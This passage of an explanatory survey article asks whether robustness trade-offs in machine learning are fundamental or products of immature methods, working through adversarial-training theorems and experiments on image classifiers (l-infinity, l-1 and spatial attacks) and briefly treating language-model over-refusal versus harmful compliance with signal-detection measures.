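# Are trade-offs between safety and robustness goals fundamental limits or products of immature methods?

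## What a trade-off is, and what would make it fundamental

In machine learning, a model is robust if it keeps behaving correctly when its input is unusual, altered or hostile. Developers usually want several kinds of robustness at once, but they often find that making a model resist one kind of failure makes another more common. Researchers disagree about whether this conflict lies in the task itself or in the way people currently build models. If it lies in the task, developers can only choose which failures to accept, whereas better research should remove a conflict caused by current methods.

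The debate began with image classifiers, where the terms have exact definitions. It now includes language models, where the competing failures are refusing too much and refusing too little.

### An image classifier with several kinds of attacker

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or truck. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still classify it correctly. An attacker might change every pixel by an invisible amount, change a few pixels strongly, or rotate the picture by a few degrees. Each such family of changes is a perturbation type, and the largest change allowed within it is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Most defenses target a single type and provide no guarantee against the others, so Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial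 Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one classifier can resist several types at once.

For changes to pixel values, researchers measure size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Three norms recur. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change. The l-2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring sign. Take an image of three grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

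| Change to the three pixels | l-infinity | l-2 | l-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.15 |
| (0.12, 0, 0) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With an l-infinity budget of 0.05, an attacker can make the faint change to all three pixels but not the strong change to one pixel. With an l-1 budget of 0.12, the attacker can make the strong change but not the faint one. Since each budget allows an attack that the other rules out, a defense against attacks within one budget may not help against attacks within the other.

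In real images the difference is much larger. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) uses budgets of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l-2 and 12 for l-1 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.03 stays within the l-infinity budget but reaches an l-1 total of about 92. An attacker with the l-1 budget could instead change twelve numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

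The budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. If it lets an attacker turn the cat into a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, and any trade-off that appears comes from a badly posed problem. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets its CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 (about 0.031) for l-infinity and 0.5 for l-2 to meet this requirement.

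Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. For a classifier f, test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a set Δ of allowed changes δ,

robust accuracy = (number of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ) / n.

Standard accuracy is the same count on unchanged images, so it can never be lower than robust accuracy. Robust accuracy requires a correct answer for every δ, but checking every δ exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still classified correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this count is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. A classifier that seems to avoid a trade-off may therefore only have been tested with weak attacks.

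A classifier tested against several perturbation types has two natural scores: its average robust accuracy across the types, and the stricter union robustness, which is its accuracy against an attacker who picks the worst type for each input. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a classifier withstands l-infinity attacks on seven of ten images and l-1 attacks on seven of ten. Its average robust accuracy is 70%. Its union robustness is also 70% if both types succeed on the same three images, but only 40% if they succeed on six different images. Tramèr and Boneh regard union robustness as the more natural measure for security, and *RAMP* (2024), a later paper on training against several norms, uses it under the name "union accuracy". It doesn't cover an attacker who blends types, for example by adding a little noise to a small rotation, and such an attacker can be stronger still.

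The usual defense is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks generated against it during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For the inner maximum, the attacker starts from a training image and changes it in small steps that raise the loss, bringing it back within the budget after each step. For the outer minimum, the defender adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered image, and the attack is then repeated on the adjusted network. With several perturbation types, the defender can train on the worst attack for each image, which targets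 union robustness, or on all the attacks together, which targets average robustness.

### A language model that has to help and to refuse

Developers train language models to decline dangerous requests, but these models can fail in two ways. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of test prompts for this failure, counts a refusal as over-refusal when a safe and plausible answer was possible. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to watch for. Harmful compliance means giving unsafe help in response to a harmful request. Such a request may be worded plainly or written as a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse.

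*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines a rate for each failure. The over-refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate is the probability that it gives an unsafe answer to a toxic one. Either rate means little alone. A model that refuses everything is useless, but it scores a perfect 0% on harmful compliance alongside 100% on over-refusal.

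The labels in this case are more open to dispute than those in the image case. Nearly everyone agrees on the label for a photograph of a cat, but people have to judge which requests are harmful and which answers are unsafe, and they can disagree. A change in the grading can therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

### Moving along a frontier and shifting it

In an invented example of a trade-off between the two rates, model A has an adjustable level of caution. At the cautious setting, it refuses 10% of harmless requests and gives harmful help on 2% of harmful ones. At the relaxed setting, it refuses 4% of harmless requests and gives harmful help on 6% of harmful ones. Model B refuses 4% and gives harmful help on 2%.

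Changing model A's setting from cautious to relaxed reduces needless refusals but increases harmful help. Both results lie on A's Pareto frontier if no other setting of A would improve one rate without worsening the other. Model B refuses fewer harmless requests than the cautious A at the same rate of harmful help, and gives less harmful help than the relaxed A at the same rate of needless refusal. Replacing either version of A with B therefore shifts the frontier and is a Pareto improvement, a change that improves at least one measured goal and worsens none.

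Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study how people pick faint signals out of noise, puts numbers on this distinction. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

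d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The quantity d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The quantity c measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower c means a more cautious model. If every harmful request that model A does not refuse counts as harmful compliance, its cautious setting has H = 0.98 and F = 0.10, which gives d′ ≈ 3.3 and c ≈ −0.4. Its relaxed setting has H = 0.94 and F = 0.04, which again gives d′ ≈ 3.3, with c ≈ 0.1. Only the willingness to refuse has moved. Model B has a d′ of about 3.8.

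Published comparisons often report only one point per model, which is often not enough to tell whether the frontier has moved. Suppose a developer's old model scored 10% and 2%, and the new one scores 4% and 6%. The new model might have a better frontier, a worse one, or the same one at a looser setting. Even an apparent Pareto improvement can mislead. If the developer had shipped model A with a clumsy instruction that left it at 10% and 6%, a successor at 4% and 6% would look like progress, even though A could already have reached that result. The formula for d′ gives a value from a single point only because it assumes a particular shape for the whole curve. Measuring each model at several settings, for instance under different system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model), is the way to check whether the frontier has moved.

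The word "frontier" can also mislead. Al Hasan and Biswas plot one point per model and define the frontier as the models that no other evaluated model beats on both rates. This frontier is a sensible guide to choosing among existing models, but it cannot show what models not yet built could do, and a single new release can change it.

Image classifiers have frontiers too, with robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks on one axis and against l-1 attacks on the other. The settings are the budget and weight that training gives each attack, so tracing the curve usually requires retraining the network for every point.

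### Four meanings of "fundamental"

A Pareto frontier is a boundary on what is achievable, and most of the dispute is over whether "achievable" means by any model at all or only with today's data, computers and training methods. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable to adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Trade-offs can be classified using the same four reasons.

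An existence limit is a trade-off that no model can escape, whatever its data or computation. Establishing one takes a proof that covers every possible model, plus evidence that the real task resembles the task in the proof. Failed attempts are not enough, because the next attempt might succeed. For example, suppose an attacker can turn a cat photograph into picture P by an allowed l-infinity change, and a dog photograph into P by an allowed l-1 change. A classifier must give P one label, so it fails on at least one of the two photographs. For language models, the counterpart would be a message that should be answered when one person sends it and refused when another person sends the same words. A single model that achieves both goals refutes an existence limit for its task. Bubeck and colleagues point to people as evidence of this sort, since they seem to classify images robustly with few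 errors, though they do make some.

A data limit is a trade-off that can be escaped in principle, but only with more training data than is available. Researchers can test for one by adding new examples while holding the method and model size fixed. If results on both goals improve, a shortage of data caused at least part of the trade-off. Another sign is a network that withstands attacks on its training images but fails on new ones. Such a network has enough capacity to be robust but has not learned a rule that generalizes.

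A computation limit can be overcome in principle, but only with an infeasibly large model or an infeasible amount of computation. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) distinguishes two cases: robust classifiers may exist but all be too slow to run, or a fast one may exist but training cannot find it in a reasonable time. Experimenters can look for a computation limit by holding the data fixed and enlarging the network or training for longer. Steady improvement on both goals is evidence of such a limit, especially if each gain requires a many times larger network or many times more training than the last. Theorists can instead prove that the required size or running time grows infeasibly large, often by assuming that some well-studied mathematical problem is hard.

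The remaining kind is the method artifact, a trade-off that a better method removes with similar data and computation. The evidence for it is a Pareto improvement in a fair comparison: the same training data, a similar network, similar computation, and attacks at least as strong as before. Fair comparisons are scarce because new methods are often introduced with larger networks and more images. For this reason, Croce and colleagues flag leaderboard entries that used extra data. Method artifacts are also hard to separate from data limits, because a better method may work by needing fewer examples. A single trade-off can also have several causes, so a better method may remove part of it while the rest remains because of an existence limit.

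### Three positions and what they predict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) supports the view that the limits are fundamental, with a proof that standard and robust accuracy can conflict even with infinite data. On this view, better methods, more data and larger models improve results up to a ceiling, after which every gain on one goal means a loss on the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) blames immature methods, because the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a robust and accurate classifier to exist. This view predicts that new training methods will keep shifting the frontier at similar data and scale until little of the trade-off is left. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) takes a middle position, that a robust classifier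 can exist but still take unrealistic amounts of data to learn. Others add that it also takes larger models and more computation. This position predicts that the frontier will shift mainly when developers increase data and scale, with each further gain requiring a larger increase, and that new methods alone will move it only a little.

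## The case for fundamental limits: proofs that some kinds of robustness exclude each other

Theorists prove existence limits for invented data sources that are simple enough to calculate with, because a direct proof about photographs would need a formula for how photographs and their labels arise, and nobody has one. They then look for signs that real images behave the same way. Several later proofs reuse the source that Tsipras and colleagues invented.

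### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example in their model has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers, or features, from which a classifier has to infer the label:

- The strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- The weak features, x₁ to x_d, each follow a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

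For a given label, the features are independent. With d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, η is 0.02, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 2η, which is 0.04 here, can subtract 0.04 from every weak feature of a class +1 example, moving each mean from 0.02 to −0.02. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they have in class −1, so a classifier that relies on their sum is wrong 97.7% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the strong feature, because turning +1 into −1 takes a change of 2.

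Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp₀/(1 − p₀). For p₀ = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19%.

The factor of 19 comes from one kind of ambiguous input, in which the strong feature is +1 and the weak features follow the distribution of class −1. Such inputs come from class −1 when there is no attacker, in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong, but from class +1 when there is one, in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. A classifier that labels them −1 is right in the 5% of cases and wrong in the 95%, so each point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. More data can't improve this rate, because the theorem also covers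 classifiers designed with exact knowledge of the distribution.

There is some evidence that real images behave similarly. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of common image collections. With few training images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, especially on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As the subsets grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a shortage of data caused the conflict, although the trend might change with far more images than these collections contain.

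They also argue that human vision, which seems both accurate and robust, may be subject to the same trade-off. On some benchmarks people make more mistakes than networks do, possibly because the networks rely on fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, people would be giving up some accuracy for robustness.

### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

In that theorem, robustness conflicts with standard accuracy, but a developer willing to accept 95% on each can have both. Tramèr and Boneh showed that this compromise fails when the model must also resist a second type of perturbation. The strong feature is safe only from attackers limited to small changes in each number. An attacker with an l-1 budget of 2 can flip it, but can do very little to the weak features, since shifting all 10,000 of them by 0.04 would require a budget of 400.

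Their Theorem 1 concerns adversarial error, which is one minus robust accuracy. With an l-infinity budget of 2η and an l-1 budget of 2, every classifier has an average adversarial error of at least 1/2 across the two types. The proof is short:

1. Write G⁺ and G⁻ for the distribution of the strong feature in classes +1 and −1, and H⁺ and H⁻ for the distribution of the weak features. Unaltered examples of class +1 follow (G⁺, H⁺), and those of class −1 follow (G⁻, H⁻).
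2. The l-infinity attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class. Class +1 then follows (G⁺, H⁻).
3. The l-1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, which costs exactly 2. Class −1 then follows (G⁺, H⁻) as well.
4. Since these two distributions are identical, a classifier answers +1 equally often on both. Call that share q. Its error on class +1 under the l-infinity attack is 1 − q, and its error on class −1 under the l-1 attack is q. The two errors sum to 1.
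5. By the same argument, class −1 under the l-infinity attack and class +1 under the l-1 attack both follow (G⁻, H⁺), and the errors on them also sum to 1.
6. The classes are equally common, so the error under each attack is the mean of its two class errors. The l-infinity error and the l-1 error therefore add up to ½(1 + 1) = 1, and their average is 1/2.
7. Steps 2 and 3 use one particular attack of each type. The best attack within each budget does at least as much damage, so the average can only be higher.

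Two simple rules illustrate the theorem with the earlier numbers. One outputs the sign of the strong feature, and the other outputs the sign of the sum of the weak features.

| Rule | Error under l-infinity | Error under the proof's l-1 flip | Error under the best l-1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

With the proof's flip, both rules have an average error of exactly 50%. The flip gives the strong-feature rule 95% error rather than 100% because it also corrects the 5% of examples on which the strong feature was already wrong. An attacker who leaves those examples alone raises the rule's average error to 52.5%. The best l-1 attacker against the summing rule uses its budget on the weak features, but this only lowers a typical sum from 200 to 198 and raises the average error to 50.1%.

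A rule that always answers +1 also averages 50%. Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive when no classifier can do better on average than such a trivial rule. The result extends to other pairs of norms whose exponents satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1, such as l-1.5 and l-3, but not to l-2, because it would be paired with itself.

This is an existence limit because none of the seven steps involves training data, network size or computing time. But it depends on the model having only two sources of evidence, each of which one attack can wipe out. Suppose the examples also had a third feature, equal to 10y in 90% of cases and −10y in the rest. Neither attack's budget is large enough to flip it, so a rule that used only this feature would err 10% of the time under either attack. Whether the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends on whether they contain evidence that survives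 both attacks.

### Rotations, and attacks that combine two types

An attacker can also rotate or shift a picture instead of changing its pixel values one by one. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that these rotations and translations fool state-of-the-art image classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 addresses the trade-off between robustness to this attack and robustness to l-infinity noise.

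To model small rotations and translations, they arrange the features in a grid. The weak features are statistically interchangeable, so the only effect of a small rotation or translation is to move the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. They also make the strong feature slightly noisy, with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, because a feature that was always exactly +1 or −1 would be easy to find after it moved.

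Theorem 2 puts the average adversarial error of every classifier at no less than 1/2 − O(1/√N), meaning that the shortfall from one half shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√N. The proof follows the same plan as before, but now the attacker has to imitate a flip of the strong feature without being able to change its value:

1. The attacker moves the strong feature to a random one of the N positions. One unusual value is hard to notice among N noisy ones, so the result is almost indistinguishable from a grid with only weak features there. The remaining difference is of order 1/√N.
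2. This holds whether the strong feature was near +1 or near −1, so both cases end up at almost the same distribution.
3. From there, the attacker makes a second move, choosing at random which feature to put in the strong feature's place. With suitable probabilities for that choice, the result closely resembles an example whose strong feature has the opposite sign.
4. Both moves together still carry the strong feature to one of only N positions, so they stay within the budget. The counting argument of Theorem 1 then applies, with an error of order 1/√N.

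Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound by simulation for one case, with α = 2, at least 200 weak features and N = 49. One classifier can keep its error below 10% under l-infinity noise, and a different one can do so under translation, but any single classifier's error averages at least about 42.5% across the two.

Tramèr and Boneh also worked out when an attacker gains by blending two types of noise, using part of each budget. An attacker gains nothing by blending l-infinity and l-1 noise against a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and answers according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. The full l-infinity budget lowers the total by some fixed amount, the full l-1 budget by another, and a blend by a weighted average of the two, which can't exceed the larger.

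Rotation and translation are different because a very small move can do most of the harm. Suppose a linear classifier's total is 1.1 above the threshold, the full noise budget lowers it by 1.0, and the most damaging move, which swaps the strong feature with its neighbour, also lowers it by 1.0. Neither attack succeeds alone. But with N = 49, swapping two neighbours takes only 2/49 of the spatial budget, so the attacker can also use 47/49 of the noise budget. Together they lower the total by 1.96.

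Blending two kinds of noise can also help an attacker against nonlinear classifiers. With an l-infinity budget of 1.5η, an l-1 budget of 3 and p₀ of about 0.977, Tramèr and Boneh constructed a classifier with a union robustness of at least 65%. But an attacker who blends the two can use two thirds of the l-infinity budget to shift the mean of every weak feature to zero, and one third of the l-1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. No feature then depends on the label, so neither this classifier nor any other can exceed 50% accuracy.

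The same construction shows how much Theorem 1 depends on its budgets. Cutting the l-infinity budget by a quarter made union robustness well above one half possible, even though the l-1 budget was raised by half.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) also proved, in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, that in a simple statistical setting no linear classifier achieves more than trivial accuracy against attackers who combine noise with spatial changes. The proof covers only linear classifiers, so it does not rule out a more robust nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network.

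### How closely real images follow the proofs

Tramèr and Boneh write that distributions like those in their theorems are much simpler than real data and "need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice". They hypothesize only that current networks learn superficial patterns that share some properties with the features in those distributions. A critic can accept every theorem and still deny that images follow such distributions, as Yang and colleagues do by measuring the distances between real image classes.

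To look for the trade-off in real images, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained some networks against a single perturbation type and others against several at once, using either the worst attack for each image or all the attacks together. The perturbation budgets on MNIST were 0.3 for l-infinity, 2 for l-2 and 10 for l-1. On CIFAR-10 they were 4/255 for l-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for l-1. The spatial attack allowed shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Engstrom and colleagues had found that gradient-based attacks do not reliably find the worst rotation, so Tramèr and Boneh evaluated the networks on a full list of small rotations and translations.

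Without a trade-off, one network could match each specialist against that specialist's own attack. Its union robustness could then be as high as the weakest specialist's score, if the different attacks succeeded on the same images. The table compares this ceiling with the score of the best network trained on several types, in percent of 1,000 test images. The last column gives that network's accuracy against an attacker who blends types.

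| Images and attacks | Ceiling without a trade-off | Union robustness reached | Against blended attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity and spatial | 91.4 | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| MNIST, l-infinity, l-1 and l-2 | 71.8 | 52.4 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and l-1 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity and spatial | 71.0 | 65.7 | 56.0 |

In three of the four cases, resisting several types of attack lowers accuracy by 5 to 8 points, in line with the 5 to 10 points of extra error that Tramèr and Boneh describe as usual. The results for blended attacks also match the theory's predictions. Mixing noise with rotation lowers accuracy by 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, while mixing two kinds of noise lowers it by only 3.

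The loss, however, is much smaller than Theorem 1 requires. In the model, no classifier has a union robustness above 50%, however good the specialists are. On CIFAR-10, where guessing among ten classes would be right only 10% of the time, a single network came within about 5 points of the ceiling. A network trained only against l-1 attacks even reached 53.4% robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks. Real photographs evidently contain a lot of useful information that survives both attacks.

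The large gap on MNIST is partly a failure of the training method. Adversarial training uses attacks that follow the gradient. A network can defeat these attacks without becoming robust by making the gradient uninformative, which is called gradient masking. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, and the networks learned first-layer filters that ignore a pixel until its brightness passes a threshold of about 0.3. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the threshold, so the filter is a real defense against that attacker. An l-1 or l-2 attacker can push a few pixels past it, but the gradient through the filter is zero below the threshold, so the attacker can't use it to choose which pixels to change.

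The effect shows up under attacks that don't use gradients. The MNIST network trained only against l-infinity noise appeared to withstand l-2 attacks on 78.1% of images when the attack followed the gradient, but on just 14.0% when it did not. The networks trained on all three noise types showed the same effect. The attacks used in training made them look robust to l-1 and l-2 noise that they could not resist, so training provided little signal to fix the problem. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that MNIST needs new training techniques, so by their own account part of this gap is due to the methods used.

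The CIFAR-10 experiments also suggest that the networks may have failed for reasons other than that no robust classifier exists. The networks trained on more than one type of attack reached 100% accuracy on their training images and failed only on new ones. That pattern is typical of too little training data, although Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorized images because they could not learn features robust to all the attacks.

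Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners where the picture no longer fills the frame. A program could check for black corners, send those images to the specialist for rotations and the rest to the l-infinity specialist, and match the two specialists' average of about 77%. The network trained on all the attacks together averaged 73.0%, even though this simple solution was available, and Tramèr and Boneh take that as a possible sign of a weakness in adversarial training itself.

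### Random rotations against worst-case noise

Tramèr and Boneh's spatial attacker searches for the most harmful rotation. In ordinary use, a classifier is more likely to receive images at random angles. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) asked whether robustness to random rotations and translations also conflicts with robustness to worst-case l-infinity noise.

Their theorem uses a variant of the same data model in which some weak features have a mean with the same sign as the label and others have a mean with the opposite sign, in a fixed pattern. A rotation scrambles this pattern by shifting the weak features, but it leaves the strong feature in place, like the central pixel of a rotated picture. If a classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − t against l-infinity noise, its accuracy on randomly rotated examples is at most tp/(1 − p), where p is the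 probability that the strong feature matches the label.

Kamath and colleagues' result is weaker than Tramèr and Boneh's. Rotation doesn't change the strong feature and small l-infinity noise can't flip it, so a classifier that uses only that feature has accuracy p against both, or 95% when p = 0.95. The theorem rules out high accuracy against both only when p is close to 1/2. The strong feature then carries almost no information about the label, and l-infinity noise alone keeps every classifier's accuracy near 50%. Kamath and colleagues derive their bound from the accuracy-robustness trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues, and it adds little evidence of a separate conflict with rotation.

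Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained networks on randomly rotated images, gradually widening the range of rotation up to 180 degrees either way. As the range widened, the networks handled rotation better but became less resistant to l-infinity attacks. The same happened with networks whose layers have rotational symmetry built in. Conversely, as the l-infinity budget in adversarial training grew, networks got steadily worse at handling rotation. The pattern appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two harder image datasets.

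In an experiment reported in the paper's *Supplementary Material*, adding random rotations of up to 180 degrees to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on rotated images from 32.5% to 53.9%. Robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks fell from about 45% to 33%, and standard accuracy fell from 79.6% to 54.3%. The 25-point loss on unaltered images suggests that the network performed poorly on the combined task as a whole, which could just as well result from too small a network or too little training as from a fundamental limit.

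Kamath and colleagues themselves treat part of the trade-off as removable. Training first for one kind of robustness and then for the other failed because the network lost the first while learning the second. When they applied both kinds of change to each image and made them gradually harder during training, the networks came consistently closer to the Pareto frontier.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

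*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that even a single perturbation type can produce a conflict. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when a small alteration leaves the true class the same, as in the usual adversarial example. It is too invariant if its answer stays the same when a small alteration changes the true class. For instance, Tramèr and colleagues changed only 20 pixels to turn a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, but an overly invariant classifier still answers 3.

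The conflict arises because pixel norms are a poor measure of what matters to people. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has an l-2 size of 19, the same as adding random noise that nobody can see. Suppose ε* is the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true class. Some changes larger than ε* still leave the true class the same. If developers train only against changes up to a size below ε*, the training doesn't protect against those larger changes, and the classifier may get the resulting images wrong. If they extend the range beyond ε*, a classifier that is robust to every change in the range must keep its answer even where the true class has changed.

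A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as solving the original classification task. With a distance that always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could build a perfect classifier from one labelled example of each class, by giving each new picture the label of the nearest example.

A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither kind of mistake, and this argument doesn't rule one out. It shows that training a classifier to give the same answer everywhere within a fixed pixel distance can't, in general, achieve that agreement. Under the strict definition of an existence limit, Tramèr and colleagues' result is therefore weaker than Theorem 1, but it applies to real images and to the way most researchers measure robustness.

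One test of the argument used MNIST digits. An automatic procedure took each digit, found the most similar training image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to look more like that image. Forty people then labelled the results. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 (an l-infinity budget), the procedure changed people's labels for 37% of the digits, and careful editing by hand changed them for 88%. A procedure that altered only a few pixels, but by large amounts, succeeded on 55%. On those successful examples, an undefended network matched people's labels 80% of the time, while a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels matched them only 38% of the time.

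They also examined a network with a mathematical guarantee that, on 87% of test digits, no l-infinity change of up to 0.4 can alter its correct answer. The guarantee holds, but it also keeps the answer the same when the altered image should get a different one. The network agreed with people on only about 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones.

A budget of 0.4 is too large, and a smaller one would avoid the most blatant cases without removing the problem. Even networks trained with l-infinity budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these altered digits than an undefended network.

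The data is partly responsible. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, which creates patterns that predict the class within the dataset but have little to do with how people read digits. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and l-infinity noise of 0.4 doesn't disturb it. A network that relies on such a pattern can be extremely robust for the wrong reason. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training attacks, the networks' labels matched people's more often, but the networks trained against large l-infinity budgets still did worse than a network with no defense.

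## The case for immature methods: well-separated classes permit robust classifiers

The impossibility proofs concern invented data, so they apply to photographs only if photographs of different classes overlap in a similar way. Yang and colleagues looked for such overlap by measuring the distances between images in four standard datasets. Images of different classes were several times further apart than the distance an attacker usually moves an image. They also proved that a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy exists whenever the classes are far enough apart, and concluded that the conflict between the two goals comes from current training methods. Their measurements cover only l-infinity attacks, and extending the argument to several perturbation types takes an extra step.

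### A classifier built from distances

A data distribution is r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, measured by the same distance that limits the attacker's changes. If the attacker can move a picture by less than r, no picture can be reached from both a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog, because those two would then be less than 2r apart.

The theorem also uses a notion of smoothness. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and pick the class with the best score. The scores are locally Lipschitz around an image x, with constant L, if

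|f(x)ᵢ − f(x′)ᵢ| ≤ L · dist(x, x′)

for every class i and every x′ within distance r of x. A small L means that the scores change slowly as the image changes, which limits what a small perturbation can do.

Yang and colleagues proved that for any r-separated distribution there is a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at budget r, built from scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. The proof constructs it:

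1. Let the score for class i be the distance from x to the nearest possible example of class i, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score.
2. Moving x by some distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, so each score changes by at most t/r. This gives the Lipschitz constant.
3. An unaltered example of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. Its own score is 0, and the others are at least 2.
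4. An attacker who moves it by at most r can raise its own score to at most 1 and lower the others to no less than 1. The correct class still has the lowest score. (There can be a tie if the budget is exactly r, but not if it is smaller.)

Standard accuracy is never lower than robust accuracy, so this classifier is also perfect on unaltered images.

### How far apart real images are

For each training image and each test image, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest l-infinity distances they found. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class subset of a large photograph collection.

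| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Distance needed (2ε) | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass. For CIFAR-10, r is half of 0.212, or 0.106. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can therefore raise the correct class's score only to about 0.29 and can't push any other score below 1.71. MNIST would also pass at the budget of 0.3 that Tramèr and Boneh used, but not at 0.4.

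Two of the datasets passed only after Yang and colleagues removed a few images. From SVHN they removed three of 73,257 entries: two copies of one image, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and another image that was very noisy. From Restricted ImageNet they removed three animal pictures that each appeared once as a cat and once as a dog, along with two noisy images. Removing them seems reasonable because no classifier can get both copies of a doubly labelled picture right, even with no attacker, and the removed images are too few to affect accuracy noticeably.

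Yang and colleagues use these measurements to answer Tsipras and colleagues, whose synthetic data is not r-separated for any r. The strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, and the weak features follow unbounded bell curves, so any combination of weak features can occur in either class. The theorem also requires a perturbation budget at least as large as the gap between the two class means of a weak feature. In the real datasets, the budget is at most about a third of the distance between the closest images of different classes.

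### Why trained networks fall short

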